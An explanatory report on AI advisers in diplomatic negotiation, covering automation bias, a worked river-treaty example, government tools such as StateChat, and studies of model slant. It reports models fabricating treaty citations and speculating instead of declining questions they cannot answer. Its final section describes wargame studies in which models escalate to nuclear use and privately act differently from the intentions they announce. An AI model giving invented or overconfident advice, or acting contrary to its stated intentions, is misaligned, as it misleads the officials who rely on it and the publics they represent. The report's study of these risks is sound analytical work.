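# AI Advice in Diplomatic Negotiation and the Risk of Automation Bias

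## How negotiators decide, and the argument that AI advice puts their judgement at risk

States use diplomatic negotiation to settle disputes and agree on common rules without force. It is one of the basic functions of an embassy under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that governs embassies. Article 3 lists negotiating with the host government alongside representing the embassy's state and reporting home on conditions in the country (text published by the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs). According to the United Nations' historical note on the treaty, *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, these functions stayed the same over two centuries while the methods of communicating with embassies changed radically.

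Diplomats, envoys and humanitarian negotiators now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to search records, draft texts, model the other side and sometimes suggest the next move. The worry is automation bias, which means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. A negotiator who does this may concede something valuable without ever finding out.

### What a negotiator decides

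A negotiator acts on someone else's behalf. *A Sustainability Toolkit for Trade Negotiators*, published by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank, explains that in most systems of government the responsible ministry receives a mandate, the instructions that set what its negotiators may offer or accept. A government may write a new mandate for each agreement or keep a standing one.

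Within the mandate, the negotiator has to judge each proposal against what would happen without a deal. This is usually called the BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a term from the handbook *Getting to Yes*. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, warns against reading the term too narrowly. The best alternative may be a deal with somebody else, or it may be to refuse the present offer and keep talking to the same party. The second option matters when the two sides cannot get away from each other, as with a married couple or a sole supplier and its only customer. The same could be said of two neighbouring states.

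A party's alternative to a deal determines its reservation point, the worst terms it would still accept. Rowe, in her MIT teaching notes *More Terms in Negotiation*, places this at the point where the alternative becomes preferable to starting or continuing the talks. If the parties' reservation points overlap, there is a zone of possible agreement, the range of terms that every party prefers to no deal. Otherwise, even skilled negotiators cannot reach an agreement unless at least one party changes its limit.

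*Skills and Techniques for Trade Negotiators* (VanGrasstek, 2022), a guide for the United Nations' trade and development body, illustrates the zone of possible agreement with the sale of a watch. The seller asks 35 dollars but would take 18. The buyer hopes to pay 10 but would go to 28. Any price between 18 and 28 dollars leaves both better off than no sale, and they bargain over where in that range the price will fall. A bold opening offer usually helps the party that makes it, unless it is so extreme that the other side takes offence or gives up.

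The buyer and seller, unlike the reader of that example, do not know each other's limits. A counterpart who insists that parliament would never ratify a clause may be stating a fact or applying pressure, and VanGrasstek considers telling the two apart one of a negotiator's hardest tasks. He thinks people learn it mostly by trial and error.

Governments have sometimes spied to learn the other side's limits instead of guessing at them. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where the major powers bargained over the size of their fleets, a secret American code-breaking office under Herbert Yardley read Japan's diplomatic telegrams. According to a U.S. Army history, the office learned Tokyo's instructions to its ambassadors, including the lowest naval ratio Japan would accept. That helped the American delegates get Japan to settle for its minimum instead of holding out for more tonnage,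 according to *The Black Chamber* (2021), a history by the US National Security Agency. However, some of the translations came late and repeated what the press had already printed.

Ordinary diplomatic reporting supported the same conclusion. In December 1921 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Warren, told Washington in the telegram *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that the Japanese would yield on the ratio as part of a general agreement on Pacific questions, including fortifications. Japan's limit on the ratio therefore depended on what it got on other issues. VanGrasstek argues that most trade talks work the same way, because parties that value a dozen issues differently can exchange concessions and both gain. Such exchanges also make the other side's limit harder to identify, because it is no longer a single number.

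Negotiators also decide on wording, putting disputed text in square brackets and working to remove the brackets. In the later rounds of world trade talks, no part of the text was final until the parties had agreed on all of it. After each session, the delegation reports to its capital. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Multilateral Environmental Negotiator's Handbook* (2023) advises delegates to record how the text reflects national positions, where other important countries stood and what remains open, and to consult that report when they prepare for the next negotiation. A misjudgement about the other side can therefore carry over into later negotiations.

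### What counts as advice

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. In automated negotiation, the software itself makes and answers the offers. *Where AI Can Replace Diplomats—and Where It Shouldn't* (Delcker, 2023) describes the best-known example, Meta's Cicero, which played the online version of *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayal, against people. Cicero sent its own messages and chose its own moves. It scored more than double the average of its human competitors, and only one of 82 players said they suspected it was not human. A "hagglebot" that gives a human delegate suggestions during talks is decision support, however capable it is, because the delegate still chooses what to say.

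Plain search and translation are not decision support. A search that returns every public statement by a foreign minister about dams gives the delegate material to read. If she asks the same program how much water that minister would concede, she gets an estimate she can act on. One chat program can do both within a minute, so the distinction is between uses, not products. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because a summary that leaves out an awkward paragraph can steer a decision without recommending anything.

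Many current AI advisers use a language model, an AI system that generates text in answer to a request. *AI for Diplomats*, a primer from Harvard's Belfer Center, explains how these models work. In training, the model learns from billions of words to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers and reward the responses that human judges prefer. When a diplomat types a question, software combines it with standing instructions, the earlier messages, and passages retrieved from a document store or the web. The model continues this text one token at a time, and the continuation is the answer. Some systems also add results from a database or a calculator. If the delegation has supplied the minutes of the last round, the answer can draw on them. But those minutes are unlikely to contain the other state's secret limit, so a figure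 for it is usually an inference, even though it reads as fluently as a date copied from a treaty.

*Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), describes an early trial in which a language model suggested ideas and researchers judged them. The researchers studied the failed plan of 1930–31 for a customs union between Germany and Austria. They asked the company Aleph Alpha to run a summary of one real instruction, from the foreign ministry in Berlin to its ambassador in Paris, through its model. The model produced five short continuations. One absurdly had Germany trying to keep Austria out of the customs union. Another hinted at bringing in Czechoslovakia, an idea that had played little part in the actual strategy but that the researchers thought was useful.

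SWP concluded that such systems can widen the range of options, but that people must still assess them. This was easier for the researchers than it would have been for a delegation in 1931, because the researchers knew how the talks had ended. The German files show that a similar proposal by a senior official, Gerhard Köpke, had reached the minister in February 1931. SWP could not establish why nobody took it up, but the case suggests that negotiators can have a good option in front of them and fail to recognise it.

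### A river and a wrong number

Suppose two states share a river that carries 100 units of water a year and are negotiating how much the upstream state must let through. The downstream state needs at least 45 units, and the upstream state would release at most 60. Each state keeps its limit secret. The zone of possible agreement runs from 45 to 60 units.

The downstream negotiator asks her AI adviser how far the upstream state will go, and the answer is 50. She presses for 50, her counterpart agrees after a show of reluctance, and they sign.

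She got 5 units a year more than her minimum, but she could have got up to 10 more. That is a tenth of the river's yearly flow, and over a twenty-year treaty it comes to 200 units, or two full years of flow. Her share of the available gain is (50 − 45) / (60 − 45), or one third. She believed the zone ended at 50, so by her calculation her share is (50 − 45) / (50 − 45), or all of it. The advice lost her at most 10 units a year, since she might not have reached 60 without it. Compared with an even split at 52.5, she lost 2.5 units a year. If she would otherwise have settled for 47, she gained 3 units a year from the wrong number.

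Nothing happens in this example to show the negotiator that the advice was wrong. If the adviser had put the limit at 70, she would have asked for 70, the upstream state would have refused however hard she pressed, and she would have had to think again. But 50 is too low, so the upstream state gladly accepts it, and its acceptance looks like proof that the adviser was right.

Negotiators misjudge the bargaining zone, the range of deals both sides would accept, even without software. In three studies reported in *Claiming a large slice of a small pie*, Larrick and Wu (2007) found that people consistently underestimated its size. They attribute this to "asymmetric disconfirmation". A negotiator whose guess about the other side's limit falls inside the zone bargains accordingly, and the guess becomes self-fulfilling. One whose guess falls outside it meets strong evidence of the error and revises.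 The group therefore ends up biased even when its first guesses are right on average. According to Medical Xpress' *Most People Don't Bargain as Well as They Think They Do* (2007), student bargainers believed they had captured between 56 and 72 per cent of the available gain. The true average was necessarily 50, since buyers and sellers divided the whole gain between them.

The findings apply only partly to diplomats, because the participants were students haggling over a price, with no AI involved. Diplomats often meet the same counterpart for years and can learn afterwards from embassies, allies and newspapers what the other side would have accepted. But the mechanism requires only a hidden limit and a counterpart with no reason to reveal it, and both are normal in diplomacy. It also casts some doubt on VanGrasstek's faith in trial and error, since negotiators may never find out about some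 of their errors. *Did You Really Get a Great Deal?*, by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, reports Larrick and Wu's remark that people who always think they have won 70 per cent will rarely stop to examine their skills.

The downstream negotiator's report to her capital will now record that the upstream limit was 50. If her ministry later adds that report to the documents the adviser retrieves passages from, the next delegation will receive the same figure, backed by an official source.

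### The argument in four premises

The argument that AI advice puts negotiators' judgement at risk starts from situations like this one. It has four premises, and there is a serious reply to each.

1. **Negotiators receive AI advice on matters that count.** An estimate of the other side's limit or a proposed counter-offer bears directly on what a state gains, in a way that a tidier draft of a speech does not. The main reply is that most use in foreign ministries is still clerical, and that few delegates ask a machine what to offer or accept.

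2. **Some of the advice is wrong or slanted in ways the negotiator cannot easily see.** In the river case the error sits in a plausible number that she has no means of checking. A slant can also enter through the material on which developers trained the model, or through the companies themselves, which, as Delcker points out, build their own idea of good diplomacy into their systems. Defenders answer that human advisers and intelligence reports are wrong and slanted too, so the fair comparison is with the advice a delegation would otherwise have had.

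3. **People accept too much of such advice.** For the harm to follow, the negotiator has to move to 50 when a sceptical look at the evidence would have kept her pushing. Against this stands the finding that people sometimes do the reverse and reject automated advice that is better than their own judgement, a habit that researchers call algorithm aversion.

4. **Having a person make the final decision does not by itself catch the errors.** The downstream negotiator had every right to refuse the figure and saw no reason to. The reply here is that human review can work if the reviewer has time, information of her own and a procedure that makes her form a view before she sees the machine's.

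The argument needs all four premises. Bad advice would do little damage if negotiators rarely received it, and advice they readily followed would do little damage if it were accurate. The fourth premise is particularly important because it casts doubt on human control of the decision, the safeguard on which most writers on the subject rely. Delcker holds that humans should always have the final say where a decision could change people's lives. SWP calls for rules on human control and responsibility and thinks it a mistake to delegate political value judgements to an AI system. Both positions are reasonable about who should decide, but neither explains how that person would find out that the upstream state could have given 10 more units.

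## Which AI tools negotiators use, and for what

In January 2022, SWP researchers found no reliable evidence that anyone was systematically using AI in diplomatic negotiations, after reviewing the literature and talking to several foreign ministries and AI developers. Some ministries did use AI for administration, such as consular work, and for partly automated public messaging. Because the conversations were confidential, the published findings relied only on public sources and would have missed any tools that governments kept secret.

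The first premise is that negotiators receive AI advice on matters that count, and whether it holds depends on what has changed since. Foreign ministries now use language models every day, and a few officials have said publicly that AI helps them prepare for talks, though they mean very different things by this. The downstream negotiator in the river example could ask her software to find the flow clause in the last treaty, summarise what upstream ministers have said about dams, draft a new clause, play her counterpart in a rehearsal, or name the figure she should propose. Each of these requests leaves her less of the thinking than the one before. She will probably notice if the software finds the wrong treaty, because she will read it, but if it proposes 50 units, she may find it hard to see why.

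A ministry's account of a tool its staff use every day is stronger evidence than a plan to build one or a seller's account of its own product.

### Retrieving records

The largest documented deployment is StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot. The department launched it in 2024, and by June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users and had spread to 98 per cent of US diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site.

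The department has a lot of material to search. In 2023 its staff wrote an average of 6,300 cables a day, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. Cables are the formal reports in which diplomats share information from their posts. The fund, a federal body, put $18.2 million into the project.

According to the U.S. Department of State's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), the first version of StateChat allowed each user one conversation, deleted it after 24 hours, took hours to process an uploaded document and had no connection to the department's own systems. Testing by about 150 people quickly showed that users needed to upload documents and reach internal data. The department worked with its cybersecurity teams from the outset to obtain a high-level security authorisation, which took about a year. The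 authorisation allowed StateChat to draw on cables, internal reports and shared files. An officer can now ask it what an embassy has reported about a counterpart's position.

A related tool, FAMsearch, answers policy questions from the department's 30,000-page Foreign Affairs Manual, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026). Users can compare its answers with the rules in the manual.

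StateChat handles sensitive but not classified information, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). Governments usually classify their fallback positions in serious talks and any intelligence on the other side's, so StateChat is unlikely to hold the material that matters most to a delegation. This limits the damage a leak could do. It also means that an officer who asks StateChat how much a counterpart will concede gets an answer based on the less revealing part of the record.

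Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, disclosed in 2026 that he had used NanoClaw, an open-source program, to build himself a diplomatic "second brain", according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. The tool gathers transcripts, speeches and other material, particularly his own contributions, into a searchable database. He joked that he no longer dares to switch it off, but insisted that people remain accountable for work they delegate.

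The column warns that such a tool could take over the briefs and country reports on which junior diplomats learn their trade. A minister who searches the database himself may also miss an outdated or out-of-context quotation that a junior officer preparing a brief by hand could have noticed. But if the database consists largely of the minister's own words, it mainly helps him remember what he has already said, and he is well placed to spot a mistake.

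### Summarising documents and opinions

A summary is closer to advice, because it reflects a choice about what to leave out. Negotiators still have good reason to want one. At a conference on AI and diplomacy in February 2026, Gabriela Ramos recalled that the UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI had involved 55,000 public comments and the positions of 193 countries, according to *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) by Digital Watch, a service that follows international digital policy.

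The German Foreign Office has said most clearly that it uses AI in negotiations to analyse documents and work out what each party wants. In 2021 the German government decided to set up data labs inside its ministries, and 16 existed by the end of 2022. Raphael Leuner, a data scientist in the Foreign Office's lab, described its work at a summit in Delhi in February 2026, as recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026). He said diplomats spend much of their time going through documents to understand other countries' positions and the influence of companies, academics and campaign groups. He named support for negotiations as one of the office's specific uses of AI.

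Leuner spoke of this as existing work. Eight months earlier, his colleague Claire Patzig had described a negotiation tool that she and her colleagues were still developing with other ministries and GIZ, Germany's development agency, for the next COP, the annual UN climate conference. They planned to release it as open source so that other delegations could use it, according to Digital Watch's *Networking Session #26 Transforming Diplomacy for a Shared Tomorrow* (2025). It is unclear whether Leuner meant this tool, but SWP's 2022 finding no longer holds for Germany, at least for preparation.

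The United Nations used software to summarise opinions in Libya before today's chatbots existed. During the peace process in late 2020, it gathered and analysed the views of thousands of Libyans through Remesh, a platform that worked on basic mobile phones and supported local dialects. Mint's columnist thinks this brought in more voices than ordinary consultations might have. The Libyan case is compatible with what SWP found a little over a year later, because a single consultation is not systematic use, and because the platform was used to inform mediators about public opinion rather than to advise them on what to propose.

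In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries met on the UN climate secretariat's campus in Bonn and used AI to prepare their positions. The system generated structured questions, identified perspectives the negotiators had overlooked and combined their contributions as they worked. The company ComplexChaos ran the project with the Centre for Multilateral Negotiations. The company's founders report in the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* that 91 per cent of participants uncovered insights they would otherwise have missed, and that coordination took 60 per cent less time.

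The session did take place, and named officials from Gambia and Ghana praised it. Sambou Kinteh of Gambia's environment ministry said it felt as if someone was in the room with him, although he was negotiating alone. The percentages are a vendor's claims, and the founders give neither the number of respondents nor the method behind the 60 per cent. People who have just tried a new tool with its makers often rate it generously. An insight that someone "would have missed" is also hard to verify, since nobody knows what the same group would have found in an ordinary meeting. A system that tells negotiators which perspectives they have overlooked already influences what they consider important.

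StateChat has by far the most users. In a department survey reported by IBTimes UK, 90 per cent of regular users said it saved them time. Those who said it did not complained mainly of poor answers and of having to verify them, which sometimes took longer than doing the task by hand. Some early enthusiasts stopped using it, partly because promised features never arrived.

The Technology Modernization Fund projects that the tool will save nearly 2 million hours in 2026. That is about 32 hours for each of its 62,000 users, or less than 40 minutes a week, whereas users report saving two hours a week on average. One possible explanation is that many of the 62,000 rarely use it. The reported savings are users' own estimates and don't measure the quality of the resulting work. Some satisfied users may have saved time by checking less, but the survey results cannot show how many.

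The State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI. Being familiar with the technology does not necessarily make employees confident, and they still have to learn when to question an answer, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* (2026), a page with commercial sponsors.

### Drafting

Drafting in a negotiation is more than clerical work because the wording is part of what the parties are bargaining over. If the software writes that the upstream state "shall endeavour to release" 50 units, where the negotiator would have written "shall release", much of the obligation is lost. A first draft can also decide where the bargaining starts. *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Gândul, cites Reuters' finding that Russians wrote the document behind the 28-point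 American peace plan for Ukraine of 2025. European and Ukrainian leaders reacted strongly because the plan favoured Moscow's demands. Whatever tools the drafters used, others had to argue against their version.

US diplomats use AI for drafting. The Technology Modernization Fund says StateChat shortens research and drafting, with cables as the main example. Writing in *Leading from the Edge*, Paul Kruchoski (2026), who spent 16 years at the State Department and now works for the consulting firm Guidehouse, gives a fuller picture of daily practice. He describes officers who combine several tools to synthesise research, translate and prepare for meetings. None of his drafting examples is a treaty text or a negotiating proposal.

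The State Department plans to have AI provide such help without always being asked. Its chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, announced in February 2026 that it would "roll out agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out several steps on their own, according to FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*. In an example from the department, reported by IBTimes UK, one agent would flag the relevant guidance while a diplomat drafts a cable on visa policy, another would check related cables and a third would suggest the format, all without a separate request.

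The department's example is harmless and doesn't involve negotiation, but the planned change could matter for negotiators. At present an officer gets a suggestion from a chatbot when she asks for one, and she may ask only when she feels unsure. An agent would also offer suggestions when she felt sure, including times when her own judgement was better.

Norman Schulz, a German diplomat who spoke alongside Leuner in Delhi, hopes his ministry will not end up writing its reports only with AI. He fears the reports would all be the same, and he thinks new ideas still come from people. Digital Watch also reports his concern that a Chinese open-source model keeps Chinese ways of thinking even when it runs on German servers, which would affect summaries as much as drafts.

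### Simulating the other side

A diplomat who practises against software that simulates her counterpart may learn which arguments work before she has to use them. She also adopts the software's assumptions about that counterpart, including any mistakes about what the counterpart wants.

The best-documented simulations are for training. In late 2025, ten teams of US diplomats spent six hours building AI training tools, including chatbots for practising negotiation. Kruchoski reports that all ten tools were ready to deploy by the end of the day and that the teams needed no software developers. In Germany, Patzig was building a prototype that puts young diplomats in many different situations and makes them come up with arguments quickly. A trainee who practises against an unrealistic opponent loses some time and perhaps picks up a bad habit, but no real concession is at stake and an instructor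 can correct the mistake.

Attempts to predict what real states will do have been less successful. SWP's second case study, with the German Foreign Office, tested whether AI could predict states' behaviour in UN General Assembly negotiations over a cybercrime resolution. The researchers saw potential but judged the results still too vague. The test was fairly favourable because states have a long public voting record, whereas there is almost no record of the secret limits they set in bilateral talks.

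Governments nevertheless want such tools. Britain is working on "novel technologies" that include AI for planning negotiation scenarios, according to a 2025 NPR report carried by its member station KIOS as *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NPR that he foresees bots that simulate Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping, so that diplomats can test responses to a crisis. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, urges the State Department to build a secure system that would include "negotiation modeling". This was among the paper's main recommendations in December 2025, so the Belfer Center probably did not believe the department already had such a system across the organisation, although a small or secret version could exist.

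### Recommending a move

The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has released an interactive program called Strategic Headwinds to help shape a settlement in talks on ending the war in Ukraine. The lab works on AI and diplomacy with money from the Pentagon's AI office. Its director, Benjamin Jensen, told NPR that his researchers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's negotiating position. The model then searches for areas of agreement that could lead to a ceasefire.

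This is close to asking for the zone of possible agreement. But the inputs are the parties' public positions, which parties have good reason to state more firmly than they mean. A model that treats these positions as firm limits will tend to find too little common ground, while one that discounts them needs some basis for deciding by how much. NPR's reporter names no delegation that has used Strategic Headwinds, and Jensen considers the use of AI in foreign-policy decisions to be in its infancy. The program is therefore a working research tool with no documented users among negotiators. The lab has also found that models differ greatly in how much they lean towards escalation or restraint.

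Kruchoski documents the case of a US officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major policy speech, synthesise cable traffic and draft strategic recommendations, finishing several days' work in an afternoon. He does not identify the officer, and the recommendations concerned general strategy, not an offer in a negotiation. He adds in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that tools of this kind "are not for high-stakes use". That may describe officers' practice accurately, but Kruchoski is a former official who favours wider use and so has reason to describe it that way.

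In June 2025 the State Department told staff that it would use its chatbot, StateChat, to pick the foreign service officers who sit on its promotion boards, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff* (2025). This use is unrelated to negotiation, but it shows the department extending a text tool to personnel selection within about a year of the tool's launch.

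The most explicit statement by a negotiator came from Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation and head of the Russian Direct Investment Fund. On 27 November 2026, he told Sberbank's AI Journey conference in Moscow that AI "certainly helps prepare for negotiations", according to the Russian state news agency TASS. He said a user can show the system a possible diplomatic agreement, get comments on it, and then ask how the agreement could "better reflect Russia's stance" and answer Russia's concerns more convincingly.

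Dmitriev described AI giving advice in the full sense, by taking a draft agreement and a national position and proposing changes to the terms. He also thought that Russian models could help prepare geopolitical breakthroughs. But he said that users must verify the results every time, according to *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*, an article on the Polish defence site Defence24.

Gândul reports that he did not specify whether he had used AI in the talks on Ukraine. Defence24 adds that he did not specify whether he had personally used Russian AI, or which model. Some headlines went further. The Ukrainian news agency UNN ran *Putin’s representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026), which describes him as discussing the Ukraine agreement with the help of AI. Another Ukrainian outlet, РБК-Украина, ran *У Путина признались, что пользуются ИИ для подготовки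 к переговорам с Украиной* (2026), meaning that people around Putin have admitted using AI to prepare for talks with Ukraine.

Dmitriev's remarks are good evidence that a senior envoy regards this sort of advice as a normal part of preparation, but they do not establish that an AI system shaped any Russian proposal on Ukraine. He was speaking in general terms at an event for promoting Russian AI, and he also talked about Chinese and American interest in joint projects. The inference is still understandable, because he is one of the Kremlin's main channels to the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, who had met Putin about Ukraine on 12 November. He knows which questions to ask an AI system and has quite possibly asked them.

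The evidence for older stories about AI in negotiations is even weaker. One claim is that diplomats used AI in 2019 trade talks between major powers to detect small shifts in the parties' positions. Another is that AI made breakthroughs possible in climate talks by finding hidden patterns of agreement. *Leveraging AI in Diplomacy* (Mamakou, Markantoni and Kargas, 2025) repeats both, citing a 2024 work by Grgic, but names neither the delegations nor the software. SWP's researchers spoke to foreign ministries after 2019 and found nothing reliable of the kind. Both stories are best left out of the count until someone identifies a user.

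### What 39 diplomats reported

Mamakou and colleagues also emailed practitioners a questionnaire and received answers from 39 people. They describe the respondents as diplomats, although the group also included advisers, consultants, trainees, and staff of international organisations and a think tank. The percentages they publish correspond to 38 answers, which implies that 15 people used AI tools daily, 8 weekly, 8 monthly, 4 rarely and 3 never.

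The respondents mostly used language tools in their diplomatic work. Twenty-seven said they used language processing, which covers translation and text analysis, and 21 said they used text generation. Only 7 used chatbots, and 4 used predictive analytics to assess risk. The survey asked about both AI and digital tools, including social media and video meetings, so its results overstate the use of AI in the ordinary sense. Respondents most often cited a shortage of training or resources as a barrier (22 mentions), followed by cybersecurity and data privacy (19 each).

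Only 4 of the 38 respondents used predictive tools, but this is weak evidence that AI in diplomacy is clerical, because the survey's categories are a poor guide to how people use a language model. Someone who asks ChatGPT to polish a speech and then asks how the other delegation will react might tick "text generation" both times. Oddly, 21 respondents generated text and only 7 used a chatbot, although most people generate text with a chatbot. Some respondents probably understood "chatbot" to mean the kind that answers the public's questions about visas.

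About a fifth of respondents wanted to learn to use negotiation simulators, about a quarter wanted scenario-planning workshops, and 63 per cent wanted an introduction to the basic concepts of AI. The respondents were a small group reached by email, so they cannot represent the world's diplomats. People interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, in which case the true share of daily users is lower than 15 in 38.

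### How much of this is advice

The cases can be sorted by what the software does and by how well the evidence supports its use.

| Use | Officials have used it | Planned, in development or research | A seller's or speaker's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | StateChat; Balakrishnan's database | Agents that find related cables | |
| Summarising | StateChat; German document analysis; Remesh in Libya | German tool for the climate conference | Benefits of the Bonn sessions |
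| Drafting | StateChat | Agents that help write cables | |
| Simulating | | Training chatbots in the US and Germany; British scenario planning; SWP's voting pilot | |
| Recommending | One US officer's draft recommendations | Strategic Headwinds | Dmitriev's general account |

The first column contains less evidence for uses in which the software takes over more of the decision. Ministries report that thousands of their officials use AI to retrieve information, summarise and draft. The only documented user of AI recommendations is an unnamed officer whose task was not a negotiation. No documented case shows a negotiator asking an AI for the other side's limit and acting on the figure it gave, as the downstream negotiator did.

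Most other examples from foreign ministries are also routine. Estonia's ministry combines its digital systems with AI for live translation and document authentication (Blaser, 2026, *Beyond Borders*). Mamakou and colleagues cite Canada's use of automation to process visa applications, and an Israeli centre that uses AI to monitor the world's media and flags about 4,000 items a day.

The record could easily be missing the uses that matter most. Foreign ministries like to publicise a chatbot that saves time, but few would announce that they had consulted one about a concession, since this would reveal something about how they prepare to the other side and embarrass them at home. Officials may also use AI where their ministry cannot see it. Kruchoski says that when the department is slow to provide a tool, staff find commercial ones outside its systems, which an official history of StateChat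 would not include.

Current evidence supports only a weaker version of the first premise than the argument needs. AI already influences what negotiators read about the other side and how they first see it described, and a German ministry has said it builds tools for that purpose. It is plausible that negotiators also regularly get AI advice on what to offer or accept, which a senior Russian envoy describes as useful, but nobody has documented how common this is.

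The State Department is in a good position to find out, because it collected usage patterns and measured how often users' requests succeeded while it was testing StateChat. It could sample requests from officers on negotiating teams, with identifying details removed, and count how many are for a document and how many are for a judgement about the other side. That count would be better evidence about the first premise than the number of hours saved.

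## How AI advice on foreign policy goes wrong

The second premise is that some AI advice is wrong or slanted in ways the negotiator cannot easily see. Researchers have found many errors and slants, some much easier to notice than others. A negotiator can look up a treaty the AI has invented and find that it does not exist, but a tendency to recommend agreement shows only across many answers, and the negotiator may read just one.

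### Invented and misread precedents

Negotiators argue from precedent, so the downstream negotiator might ask whether any upstream state has ever guaranteed half a river's flow. A language model responds with text that is likely to follow such a question, usually a treaty name, a year and an article number, and it can produce these whether or not the treaty exists. A system that retrieves real treaties is less likely to invent one, but it can still cite the wrong article for a claim.

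fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on American diplomacy, mentions an evaluation in which popular AI tools failed to give accurate citations 60 per cent of the time on average. One model, Grok 3, failed 94 per cent of the time. The figures are second-hand and do not concern treaties, so they are a good reason to check citations but a poor estimate of how often a ministry's own system gets one wrong. The essay also cites a finding that models are bad at declining questions they cannot answer accurately, and offer speculative answers instead. That is a bigger problem for negotiators, because the other side's secret limit is exactly such a question.

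Models also misread real material. When CSIS researchers asked a model about "deterrence in the Arctic", it took deterrence to mean policing and speculated about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs, according to the NPR report on KIOS. Jensen, the Futures Lab's director, blames the training material, which contains far more about celebrities than about the Cuban Missile Crisis. He thinks training on peace treaties and diplomatic cables would help. No diplomat would act on the snowball answer, but a similar mistake could sound much more sensible, for example if a model recommended an old ceasefire as a precedent without mentioning that it had depended on an outside guarantor.

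### Leaning towards force or towards agreement

The Futures Lab has also measured slant directly. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) worked with the company Scale AI, where a team of postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario asked what one of the states involved should do, and at first called them "Actor A" and "Actor B". The team then put real countries in these roles, which produced 66,473 questions, and gave the questions to seven models.

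The models had to choose from two or three fixed answers. In one scenario, a state declares a border treaty void, its neighbour regards the matter as settled, and the disputed land contains key resources. The model can recommend accepting the neighbour's position or sending troops to occupy the area in the hope of negotiating a better border.

The scenarios had no correct answers, so the team counted how often each model chose each option. They calculated the percentages for each scenario and then averaged across scenarios, because a few scenarios appeared more than 1,500 times and most appeared fewer than 100 times. They ran the commercial models five times and averaged the results.

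On escalation questions that offered only force or no force, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 per cent of the time and the smaller Llama 3.1 model about 45 per cent, according to the web page for CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. NPR reported that GPT-4o and Claude were both under 17 per cent. Qwen2, a Chinese model, chose force almost 45 per cent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro about as often, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. These figures cover only the two-choice questions, not all 400 scenarios.

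The two figures measure how often each model chose force, not how often it was wrong. If force had been the wise choice in a third of the scenarios, Claude would have chosen it too rarely and Llama too often. Even the most aggressive models usually chose not to use force, although fp21 treats the benchmark as evidence of a systematic bias towards escalation. The gap between models matters most for a foreign ministry, because the advice it receives on the same crisis could depend on which product it bought.

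The results also depended on which answers the models were offered. When the team added a threat of force as a middle option, Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly chose it and no longer stood out as escalatory. Every model was less likely to recommend a large intervention when a smaller one was available. A negotiator who asks whether to walk out or sign may therefore get different advice than one who also mentions adjourning for a week.

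The models' bias towards cooperation may matter more to negotiators than their bias towards force. Every model recommended the cooperative option more than 75 per cent of the time to each of the study's five main countries: the United States, Britain, China, Russia and India. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* calls this a latent bias towards diplomacy, which probably arises because the training material often discusses Western-led institutions.

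In one of the cooperation scenarios, a trade agreement on cars would lower prices, but unions fear that jobs will move abroad. The model can only recommend joining or rejecting the deal, whereas a real negotiator would probably ask for a transition period or a safeguard for workers. The benchmark therefore measures willingness to sign more than skill at bargaining. An adviser that leans toward signing could still do damage in the river talks by recommending that the negotiator take 50 when she could hold out for more.

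Comparing several models might not reveal this lean, because the differences between models were statistically significant only for escalation. A delegation that asked three models whether to sign could get "yes" from all three and mistake a shared lean for independent confirmation.

### Crisis simulations

A single multiple-choice question leaves out the other side's response, so researchers have also had models act as decision-makers for rival nations, beginning with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). It tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were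 rare outliers. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

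At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

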